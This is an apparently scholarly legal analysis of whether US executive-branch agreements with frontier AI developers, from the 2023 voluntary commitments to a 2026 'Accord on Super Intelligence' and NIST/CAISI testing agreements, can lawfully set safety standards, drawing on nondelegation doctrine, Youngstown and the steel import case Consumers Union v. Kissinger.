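# Legal Limits on Letting AI Developers Set Safety Standards Through Agreements with the Executive

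## Agreements between governments and AI developers, and who may make law

A negotiated commitment is a safety promise that a government's executive branch negotiates with AI developers and that no statute requires. Since 2023, the US federal government has relied on such promises for much of its policy toward frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

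American law allows a company to promise to test its products, and allows a president to ask it to. Legal problems arise when an agreement does something that normally requires a law, such as binding companies that never signed it. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing what governments and developers have agreed to, and which decisions the US Constitution leaves to Congress.

In American law, an "executive agreement" usually means a binding agreement with another country that the president concludes without the Senate's consent, as the Congressional Research Service briefing *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) explains. Its authority comes from a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. Here the phrase means an understanding between the executive branch and private companies. The same authority does not carry over, because a power to deal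 with foreign governments does not by itself include a power over how Google tests a model. These understandings more closely resemble what the Congressional Research Service calls a non-binding instrument, a political commitment between governments that changes no legal duty but can create moral and political reasons to comply.

### From the 2023 commitments to the Accord

On 21 July 2023 President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to announce eight promises, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The most demanding was to red-team every major release, which means attacking one's own model to find out what harm it can do. The companies promised to involve outside experts in this and to examine weapons development, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself.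 They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, to reward outsiders who report flaws, to mark AI-generated audio and images, and to publish reports on what each new model can and cannot do. The last two promises, on research into societal risks and on using AI against problems such as cancer, are so general that it is hard to see how a company could break them. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

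Two details of that text matter more legally than the list. The White House called the promises only a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies meant to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The companies also agreed to create or join a forum to develop and adopt shared safety standards. The idea of developers writing standards together reappeared three years later in the Accord.

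The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* reported that no regulator would enforce the promises, that experts thought they mostly described what the companies already did, and that each company could interpret them in its own way. It added that the companies had a motive for signing, since self-policing might forestall legislation or at least shape it. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments a bridge to government action.

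Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts that he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial mobilization, to require testing of AI models. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. In late October 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same elements as the Accord, was still before Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

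The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further on paper. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul, and the sixteen companies that agreed included Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, G42 and Zhipu.ai as well as the large American developers. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. It also undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the risk under those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from home governments "as appropriate",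 and may change its approach as the science moves if it explains the change publicly. Outsiders can therefore check a company against little besides its own framework.

The testing agreements between the US government and individual developers are narrower and more practical. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each memorandum gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute was created because of Biden's executive order. It continued after the order was rescinded, but the Trump administration restructured it as the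 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus from safety toward security.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials said they had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Agreements without a statute behind them can therefore produce substantial testing and survive a change of president, but their terms depend on what the agency's leaders want. The public also learns little from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*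 (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (the June order) directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models before release. In early August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported on the meeting and said that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the secrecy. The Accord followed at the end of September. In this one-page document, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia commit to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, with no penalties or enforcement mechanism (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

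The link between these agreements and legislation has weakened over these three years. Biden's officials presented their commitments as a stopgap until binding rules arrived. The Accord's signatories said only that codifying their steps "may make sense" over time, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

### Statutes, orders, rules and promises

Under the US Constitution, Congress makes law, the president and the agencies under him carry it out, and courts interpret it and decide whether the other branches have followed it. The standard example of this separation, cited by the National Constitution Center, is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held that, despite the urgency, he could not do so because neither a statute nor the Constitution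 gave him the power.

Four kinds of document come up again and again in AI policy, and press reports often blur them.

| Document | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Both houses of Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto | Everyone within its terms | Congress repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
| Executive order | The president alone | Federal officials; private parties only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power | The same or a later president signs another order |
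| Agency rule | An agency acting under a statute, normally after public notice and comment | Members of the public whom the statute lets the agency regulate | The agency repeats the procedure, or Congress or a court overturns the rule |
| Promise | A company, perhaps at an official's request | No one in law, unless it amounts to a contract or another law attaches consequences to it | The company withdraws it or stops keeping it |

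An agency rule gets its legal force from a statute. An executive order that binds private companies must also rest on a statute, or on a power that the Constitution gives the president directly. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on neither to bind developers. It directs federal officials, provides that developers "would be able to" take part, and, under section 5(c), gives no one a right to enforce it in court.

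The same standards can pass from one of these forms to another, and their legal effect changes as they do. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu 2026) traces this process in the cybersecurity framework that NIST published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memorandum gave federal agencies 90 days to report on how they were applying the framework, with their technology budgets at risk. It then reached government contractors through procurement rules. It stayed voluntary for private critical infrastructure in general, because the president was directing only the executive branch. State legislatures went further, though the framework's content had barely changed. Ohio, Utah and others passed statutes that give an organization a defense in data-breach suits if its security program follows recognized standards such as NIST's.

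### What Congress may hand to others

Congress cannot write every detail of every program, and the Constitution does not require it to. The nondelegation doctrine forbids a legislature from giving away its power to make law. This is much narrower than a ban on all delegation, as Volokh explains in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. An agency may fill in the details once Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle", meaning that the statute makes clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority.

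Volokh discusses *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a program in which Congress, an agency and a private company each had a role. In 1996 Congress required telephone carriers to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect an amount "sufficient" for those purposes and set conditions on the services the FCC could subsidize. The FCC wrote a formula for the payments. Each quarter, a private non-profit company projected the fund's costs and the carriers' revenues, and the FCC reviewed the figures, revised them if necessary and approved them. Six of the nine justices upheld the whole arrangement.

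They treated it as raising two separate questions: whether Congress had let an agency legislate, and whether the government had let a private body govern, which is the concern of the private nondelegation doctrine. A scheme can pass one test and fail the other. The distinction matters for AI because most of the people with the technical knowledge work for the companies, and a statute with perfectly clear goals could still give those companies too much control over their rivals.

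Courts rarely strike down a law for delegating too much power to an agency. The Supreme Court has done so only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That record suggests a well-drafted AI statute would be fairly safe. It is less reassuring for an agreement with no statute underneath, because a court would have no "intelligible principle" from Congress on which to uphold it.

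### Why policy choices belong to a legislature

One reason is accountability, since voters need to know whom to blame for a bad decision. Justice Kavanaugh, concurring in the FCC case, worried about agencies that no elected official controls, but not where the elected president is in charge. An agreement that a president signs in public provides fairly good accountability by that measure. It provides less once something goes wrong, because the president can blame the companies that designed the controls, while they can cite the president's endorsement.

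A second reason is that negotiation has weaker procedural safeguards than legislation or agency rulemaking. A bill has to pass two houses that answer to different constituencies. The Heritage Foundation's *Legislative Vesting Clause* traces this point to James Madison's argument that a second chamber doubles the people's security. Agency procedure also lets outsiders object. When the FCC proposed that carriers pay 25.2% of the relevant revenue for the first quarter of 2022, the non-profit Consumers' Research used the 14-day comment period to ask for 0%. The FCC took no action on the request, and Consumers' Research petitioned a court and eventually reached the Supreme Court. The group lost, but it could see the proposed rate before the rate took effect, object to it and get a reasoned answer. A small AI lab that dislikes a private rulebook has no comparable way to challenge it.

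The third reason is that agreements can affect people who have no part in negotiating them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry, objecting that private persons often have interests adverse to those of others. This problem can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. An annual audit by a specialist firm might cost a large developer almost nothing by its standards but ruin a company a hundredth of its size, and the large developer has no duty to consider the smaller company's interests. Customers and people whom a model might harm are even further removed from the negotiations.

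Legislatures, however, are slow. Liu notes that AI can change faster than a bill can get out of committee, and gives as an example the AI Civil Rights Act, which its sponsor introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025 without getting a floor vote. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments are a Game Changer*, a commentary on the 2023 commitments, argues that voluntary promises have the advantage of avoiding legal challenges that mandatory requirements could face. Ball and Frazier doubt that any existing statute lets the president compel developers to submit models for vetting, but they think developers have good reasons to agree to a short testing period, starting with the bad publicity they would face if an untested model caused an attack.

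These are good arguments for asking companies to make promises, but they do not justify giving a promise the force of law without a vote. People may hope that a vote will come later, but often it does not. In 2012 the Obama administration published a voluntary Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, and the president said he would work with Congress to enact its principles. A draft bill appeared in 2015, but industry and consumer advocates both attacked it, and no member of Congress sponsored it.

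### Four things an agreement can do

The simplest kind of agreement records only a promise. For example, a developer might sign a joint statement that it will hire an outside auditor, but face no consequence from the government if it never does. Such a promise raises few legal objections, and the practical question is whether anyone can enforce it.

An agreement can also record a promise made under government pressure, as when a developer hands over a model for 30 days of testing because officials have hinted that they will otherwise block its release. The legal questions are then whether the officials had authority to make the threat, and whether they in effect imposed a requirement without following the necessary procedure. Such pressure can be hard to see from outside. The Congressional Research Service's account of the voluntary June order mentions that the administration had also required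 Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which other developers presumably noticed and may have considered when deciding whether to cooperate.

An agreement can go further and give legal force to standards that developers write. If the Accord's six companies settled on an audit standard and the Commerce Department then barred any developer from releasing a model that failed it, companies that had no part in writing the standard would have to obey it.

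Finally, an agreement can purport to relax a law that already applies, for example if officials assured developers that antitrust enforcers would ignore a pact to slow down releases. Congress can permit something similar by statute. Ball and Frazier point to Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to set up voluntary arrangements among companies that might otherwise breach antitrust law. Without such a statute, an official's assurance is limited by the president's duty to enforce the laws Congress has passed.

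The nondelegation doctrine applies directly only when developers' standards acquire legal force. The doctrine concerns transfers of government power, and a company that decides how to test its own model exercises none, even if the president endorses its decision. So the Accord is not an unlawful delegation merely because developers shaped its terms. Deciding what competitors must do is different, because normally only government can do that.

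One agreement can do several of these things, and it can change character without anyone editing a word of it. If a federal agency began to demand Accord-style audits from every company seeking an export license, a bare promise would have turned into a condition of doing business, and a court would have to look at what the agency did with the text as well as at the text. A reviewer can take the questions in this order:

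1. What legal force does the agreement have, and did the executive branch need a statute to make it?
2. If the agreement or anything built on it binds companies, has Congress made the underlying policy choice?
3. Have the developers received government power, in particular power over competitors or the public?
4. Could the companies realistically have refused?
5. Which existing laws does the agreement leave standing, including antitrust law, state law and the executive's duty to enforce statutes?
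6. Who can go to court, whether to hold a company to its promise or to challenge the agreement itself?

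## Does the agreement have legal force, and did the executive need a statute?

A document's title is a poor guide to its legal force. "Accord" and "joint commitment" have no fixed meaning in American law, and a paper headed "memorandum of understanding" can be a contract. A reviewer learns more from the verbs, the deadlines, the consequences of a breach, and who signed for the government. If nobody took on a legal duty, the executive branch probably needed no statute to make the agreement. Any legal duty has to rest on a law, which the reviewer should be able to name.

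### The Accord, clause by clause

President Trump posted the Accord on his social media site late on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

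The Accord, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), begins with the signatories' opinion that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", starting with sound internal processes at every company that trains and deploys frontier models. That includes companies that did not sign. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft had joined the 2023 commitments and has a testing agreement with CAISI, so it probably has no general objection to such documents. But an agreement does not bind a company that never joined it, so the Accord only expresses other companies' opinion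 about how Microsoft should behave.

Next come the four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | What each company should have | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks; safeguards against models hacking other systems | Which tests to run, and what result counts as a failure |
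| Internal checking team | Staff who confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | How far the team must stand apart from the people who build the models |
| External auditor or evaluator | An independent assessment of whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what methods to use, and whether anyone outside the company sees the report |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the other three layers and see that problems get fixed | What the directors must do if an auditor finds a serious risk |

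The National Law Review identifies most of the gaps in the right-hand column. It adds that the signatories provided for no penalties, no government certification and no federal agency to supervise compliance. They also set no deadlines, so a company that had not chosen an auditor after a year could say it was still looking for one.

The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the layers. Press reports can make this sound stricter than it is. An agency story in the Free Press Journal, for example, used its own words, "mandates" and "required". Connor Martin is a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates binding security agreements with companies under a statute. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he argues that any government lawyer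 would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because no one could show that a company had violated them. He finds one exception, a promise near the end that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

Martin is right about most of the page, but he passes over one sentence. After calling the controls and audits critical to a safe future, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This is the best support for arguing that the Accord is binding, because the companies are speaking for themselves rather than about what companies in general ought to do. But "committed to" can express determination as easily as duty, and the same sentence begins with "regardless of whether this is required of companies", which people who believe they are creating a requirement do not usually write.

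The six companies' promise to meet is at least easy, in principle, for outsiders to check. But the text sets no date or agenda and does not require the companies to agree on anything. Regular meetings among competitors also raise antitrust questions that the text does not address.

The remark that codifying the steps "may make sense" over time does not commit anyone to support a bill or the president to oppose one. It is useful to a reviewer mainly as evidence that the signatories did not think the steps were already law, because there would then be no reason to turn them into law later. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that nobody was contemplating a law or regulation in the near future.

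Some of the supervision Trump described is not in the agreement itself. Rugaber and colleagues report that he spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior federal officials. Crowell & Moring describe its job as coordinating federal policy, consulting companies and other groups, and reporting within 120 days, by early February 2027. They mention no power to inspect a company or punish it for breaking a promise.

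### Whether the Accord is a contract with the United States

A court can enforce even an informal, loosely worded agreement if it has the elements of a contract. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals in contract suits against the federal government, listed those elements in *Trauma Service Group v. United States* (1997). The parties must have intended to contract, with an offer and an acceptance, and each side must have given something in exchange (consideration). The government's representative must also have had actual authority to bind the government. Courts also want terms definite enough that they can tell a breach from performance.

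The Accord may not meet the first of these. When a reporter asked Trump whether the agreement was binding in any way, he answered, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). A court would probably not take that to mean legally binding. He also called the agreement "almost like a constitution", but a judge is unlikely to treat that comparison as evidence of a contract. Amodei, one of the companies' leaders, told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", which suggests that the parties had not yet settled the terms most relevant to a contract.

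The Accord's terms are also vague. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky notes that the signatories did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and proposed no way to measure either. Suppose Meta gave an evaluator two weeks with a finished model and no access to records of its training. Experts would disagree about whether that was an independent assessment or a demonstration, and nothing in the Accord would help a judge decide.

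Although the president signed the Accord, it is hard to find any consideration from the government. The sentence of commitment covers "our companies", and the president was not signing for a company. No published clause has the government promising money, access or protection from regulation. One could argue that there was an unspoken bargain, in which the companies promised audits and the administration promised to leave them alone. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom Nautilus quotes, reads the Accord in roughly that way. This may well describe the politics correctly, but the argument would be unlikely to succeed in court. Under the "unmistakability" doctrine, which the Supreme Court discussed at length in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), courts do not find that the government has bargained away a sovereign power, such as the power to regulate, unless the contract's own terms make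 that unmistakable.

A binding agreement also requires an official with authority to make it. Someone who deals with the federal government bears the risk that an official has promised more than the law allows. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat qualified for federal insurance. Drought destroyed the crop, and the Supreme Court held that the farmers could not recover because the regulations excluded reseeded wheat. Under statute and regulation, agency heads hold the authority to sign ordinary federal contracts and delegate it to designated contracting officers. No statute gives the president a general power to buy safety audits from AI companies.

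However, the Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. Tingey* (1831) that the United States can make contracts suited to its lawful functions without an act of Congress authorizing each one. The Court still refused to enforce the bond in that case, because officials had required a navy purser to sign it to keep his post, on terms the law did not prescribe. So a president might have some room to contract about AI, but a commitment that officials extracted without legal authority could be unenforceable.

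The Accord is therefore almost certainly not a contract with the United States. The lack of intent would be enough to settle this, and the weaknesses in the terms and the exchange further support that conclusion. A company's public promise may still have consequences under other law. Mehta points to the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices, but that power comes from a statute and would exist even if the president had signed nothing.

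CFIUS agreements differ on each of these points. Congress authorized the committee to reduce the security risks of foreign investments, and Martin explains that the law requires its agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

### The president's power to act without Congress

An agreement without contractual force might still be unlawful if the president had no power to make it. The usual starting point is Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel-seizure case, which later courts have relied on more than the majority opinion. Jackson thought that a president's power depends on how his action relates to what Congress has done, and he described three situations:

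- **Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is then at its greatest, because he can use his own constitutional powers together with everything Congress can delegate.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority. Jackson expected the outcome here to depend more on events than on abstract theory.
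- **The action is incompatible with Congress's expressed or implied will.** The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold him only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed Truman's seizure of the mills in the last group. Congress had passed several statutes on when the government could take private property, and Truman had not followed any of them. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the president seize plants during labor disputes. Under Jackson's approach, an existing statutory procedure can count against a president even if no statute expressly forbids what he did.

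Truman used compulsion, however, so *Youngstown* does not directly settle what happens when a president persuades companies to do something he could have ordered only through a procedure set by Congress. That question reached the courts two decades later in another case about steel.

### Steel import limits and *Consumers Union v. Kissinger*

The closest precedent for the Accord is *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Kissinger* (1974), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Annual steel imports had risen from about 1.2 million tons in 1957 to about 18 million in 1968, mostly from Japan and Western Europe, and members of Congress had introduced bills to impose quotas. Johnson administration officials thought the problem was temporary. They worried that mandatory quotas would provoke retaliation and be hard to end, and that formal agreements with foreign governments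 would cause diplomatic trouble. So the State Department negotiated directly with the foreign steel producers.

After six months of talks, associations of Japanese and European steel producers sent the secretary of state letters saying they intended to keep their shipments below specified tonnages from 1969 to 1971. At President Nixon's direction, the State Department obtained new letters covering 1972 to 1974. The limits for 1972 were about 6.5 million tons from Japan and 8.0 million from Britain and the European Community, and they grew by 2.5% in each of the next two years. Stainless, tool and other alloy steels had separate limits. The arrangements covered 85% of American steel imports, according to the trial court's decision in the same case, *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Rogers* (D.D.C. 1973).

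The producers called their undertakings voluntary but said they assumed that the United States would not unilaterally restrict their steel and that the arrangement broke no American or international law. They also offered to consult with American officials about any problems and expected the officials to do the same.

Congress had already provided ways to limit imports. Under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the president could raise tariffs, set quotas or negotiate limits with foreign governments if imports were injuring an American industry, but only after the Tariff Commission, an independent agency, had investigated, held public hearings and found that earlier trade concessions were a major cause of the injury. A separate section let the president restrict imports that threatened national security, after another investigation. The State Department considered both options but didn't use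 them. Its officials did not think that trade concessions had caused most of the increase in imports, and they saw national security as only part of the problem.

Consumers Union sued State Department officials and steel producers, claiming that the producers had violated the Sherman Act (the main federal antitrust statute) and that the officials had bypassed the trade statute. It later agreed to the permanent dismissal of the antitrust claim, which left the question of whether the executive branch had regulated foreign commerce without authority.

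Judge Gerhard Gesell, in the trial court, ruled partly for each side. He declared that the executive could make arrangements with foreign steel companies without going through the Trade Expansion Act, as long as the arrangements did not violate other legislation on foreign commerce. He relied on the president's leading role in foreign affairs and thought Congress would have to be far more explicit to take this power away. But he also declared that the steel arrangements were not exempt from antitrust law and that the executive could not exempt them.

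Both sides appealed. The D.C. Circuit upheld Gesell's first declaration by two votes to one and vacated the second, on antitrust, which no longer has any legal effect. The judges vacated it because nothing in the record showed that the executive had tried to grant an exemption, and because Consumers Union had given up its antitrust claim. They did not hold that the declaration was wrong, but a lawyer who relies on Gesell's antitrust reasoning today has to present it as one judge's argument and find other authority for the point.

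#### Why the majority found no conflict

Judge Carl McGowan, writing for the majority, began with the powers Congress had delegated in the trade statute. Without a statute, the president could not change a tariff, order customs officers to turn goods away or impose a mandatory quota. He had to follow the statute's procedure if he used the delegated power, but he had not claimed to use it, so the procedure did not apply.

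McGowan then noted that nobody could enforce the letters as contracts or as law, and that the executive could not penalize a producer who shipped too much. When Japanese producers exceeded their limits in 1969, and all the foreign producers did in 1972, customs officers let the extra steel in. The two sides consulted, and the producers reduced the next year's limit by the excess. The arrangement also left the president free to impose restrictions if he later thought them necessary, and Congress free to pass any import law it liked.

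The majority acknowledged that the producers had not acted out of goodwill. McGowan compared the State Department's conduct to what all presidents do when they urge an industry to change course and warn, openly or by implication, that they will otherwise use their existing powers or ask Congress for new ones. Judge John Danaher called this "jawboning" in his concurrence. Under this reasoning, a president does not need a statute to make such a request, even while mentioning the possibility of regulation.

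#### Judge Leventhal's dissent

Judge Harold Leventhal quoted Jackson's "lowest ebb" passage and argued that the president had acted against Congress's implied will. Over forty years, trade statutes had given presidents wide discretion over imports, but nearly always on condition that the people affected could comment first. Congress had considered giving the president power to restrict imports without those procedures in 1962 and 1971, and had declined both times. American steel companies had helped shape the limits through their talks with the State Department, but companies that bought steel had no hearing at which to object to higher prices.

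He thought the limits were more than statements of intent because they were specific to the ton, followed negotiations that American officials had started, and came with assurances in return. He reasoned that no steel company gives up sales in a large market for nothing. He took the reductions after excess shipments as evidence of an obligation, and he thought the executive could find ways to punish a producer for breaking its word, such as cutting aid to the producer's country.

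Leventhal accepted that a president may make speeches, urge people to buy American goods or announce that he will seek legislation. But a president plainly could not close the ports to foreign steel by proclamation without a statute. Leventhal drew the line where an appeal to companies becomes an obligation. He called the majority's view "dangerous doctrine" and warned that it would let presidents make similar arrangements with every industry, in domestic as well as foreign commerce.

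Despite his strong language, he would have applied his ruling only to the future and delayed it for 90 days, so that the president could use the statutory procedures or ask Congress for authority. He thought the president could probably have justified the limits under the national security section by holding the required investigation.

Leventhal probably described the steel producers' behavior more realistically. A company that makes up for exceeding a limit by shipping less the next year is treating the limit as an obligation. But his test requires judges to decide when a promise has become firm enough to count as an obligation, and almost any successful negotiation would produce promises that come close. The majority's test is easier to apply, because a judge can read the document and ask what officials may legally do to a company that ignores it. It also binds federal trial courts in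 Washington, where many suits against the executive branch begin, though courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

### How far a foreign-trade case applies to AI safety

The steel case concerned foreign companies, and presidents have constitutional powers in foreign affairs that they lack at home. This is a strong objection to applying Gesell's reasoning to domestic agreements, because he relied on those powers. It is a weaker objection to applying the appeals court's majority opinion. McGowan reasoned mainly from the fact that nobody could enforce the letters, and he compared them to ordinary presidential pressure on industry, which is at least as common at home. Leventhal also understood the majority's rule to cover domestic commerce, which was why it alarmed him.

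Congress has legislated less on AI safety than it had on trade, which makes the Accord easier to defend on this point than the steel letters were. In 1974 the majority had to explain why a detailed trade statute did not apply. No federal statute sets a general procedure for imposing safety controls on frontier models, so the president had none to avoid. The FRONTIER Act was only a bill when he signed the Accord, so it did not limit his power. If Congress enacted it with its own audit procedure, a later agreement with different audit terms would look more like the steel letters, and Leventhal's argument would become more relevant.

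A third difference favors the president less. The steel producers were abroad, and the executive in that case claimed no power to punish them. AI developers in the United States sell to federal agencies and need export licenses, and the administration had made Anthropic suspend access to a model before the Accord. A court would ask whether officials had tied any of these powers to the developers' promises. If they had, it could not simply say, as the 1974 court did, that the executive had no sanctions.

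In two later cases, the same appeals court reviewed domestic standards to which a president had attached consequences. In 1978 President Carter announced voluntary limits on wage and price increases, and required companies seeking federal contracts worth more than $5 million to certify that they complied. The court upheld the requirement in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). It looked for statutory authority rather than treating the requirement as mere persuasion, and found that authority in the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which allows the president to set policies for economical and efficient purchasing.

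In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the court struck down President Clinton's order allowing the government to refuse contracts to companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Federal labor law let employers hire such replacements, and the court held that Clinton could not use the government's purchasing power to regulate labor relations in conflict with that law. Carter's limits on pay and prices were called "voluntary", but the executive needed a statute once a company could lose a contract for not complying.

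### What follows for the Accord

Together, these cases suggest that the executive needs no specific statute to obtain a promise if nobody can enforce it, it carries no official penalty, and it leaves Congress and later presidents free to act. They also suggest that once officials attach a legal consequence to the promise, a statute must authorize that consequence, and the consequence must not conflict with other statutes.

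As signed, the Accord is on the safe side of this line, and it would probably be lawful even under Leventhal's test. The steel letters specified tonnages for each year and product, and recorded the producers' assumption that the American government would not restrict their exports. The Accord has no numbers, and its signatories left later legislation open. Leventhal's concern for people who had no chance to comment applies to smaller AI developers and the public, but it was a legal argument in 1974 because Congress had required hearings. There is no such requirement for AI, so it is now mainly an argument about good policy.

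In Jackson's terms, the president was probably acting where Congress had neither granted nor denied him a specific power. He needs little authority there to ask for a promise and sign a statement of support, but would need much more to order an audit.

This conclusion covers only the document, not everything officials might build on it. If the overseer Trump planned to name only collected progress reports from willing companies, little would change. But if the overseer could recommend that the Commerce Department refuse an export license to a company without an acceptable auditor, the department would need to show that export-control law allowed refusal for that reason. The president's signature on the Accord would not provide that authority, because he cannot give an agency a power that Congress has withheld.

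### The statutory basis of the CAISI testing agreements

CAISI's testing agreements with individual developers need a separate analysis. A president can give a speech about AI safety without a statute, but an agency has only the powers Congress gives it and needs authority even to spend staff time on testing. CAISI is part of NIST, so its authority has to come mainly from NIST's statutes.

Three provisions in Title 15 of the US Code are the most likely basis:

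- **Section 272**, part of the law that established NIST, sets out its work on measurement and standards and lets it enter into contracts and cooperative research arrangements for those purposes.
- **Section 278h-1**, which Congress passed with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, covers AI directly. It allows NIST to support measurement research, best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, including work on safety, security, auditing and benchmarks.
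- **Section 3710a** allows federal laboratories to make cooperative research and development agreements with companies. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not money.

These provisions fit voluntary testing well. A developer gives NIST access to a model, NIST's staff measure what the model can do, and both learn something about how to measure it. On this reading, the agreements belong in Jackson's first category because Congress authorized them, and they have a stronger legal basis than the Accord. They also do not depend on Biden's 2023 executive order, because these statutes remained in force after it was rescinded.

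The agreements are also more likely to qualify as contracts. Each covers a specific subject, and one developer gives one agency access to a model in exchange for the results of expert testing. NIST has statutory power to contract, so its authority is easier to establish than authority for the Accord. But not every memorandum of understanding is enforceable. When NIST announced the 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, it described feedback that the institute planned to give, which is weaker than promising to give it. A reviewer would need to check whether the full text uses "shall" or "intends to", who signed it, whether either side can withdraw at will, and whether the parties disclaimed legal obligations.

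If an agreement is a formal research agreement under section 3710a, NIST must keep confidential the trade secrets and commercial information it obtains from the company, and it can protect some of the resulting data for up to five years. Developers have an obvious reason to want this protection before they hand over an unreleased model. NIST used this form of agreement for the consortium of companies and researchers it set up alongside the original institute, but a memorandum of understanding does not automatically qualify.

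The three provisions allow CAISI to test a model that a developer offers, but not to demand one, set a passing score or forbid a release. A developer that ends its cooperation might breach its own agreement, if the text is binding, but it would not violate the NIST statutes. If Commerce officials required every developer to submit each new model to CAISI and wait for approval, they could not defend the requirement as an extension of the existing agreements. They would need another statute that gave the department power over releases, and would normally have to use the public procedure for making a binding rule.

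## Has Congress made the policy choice?

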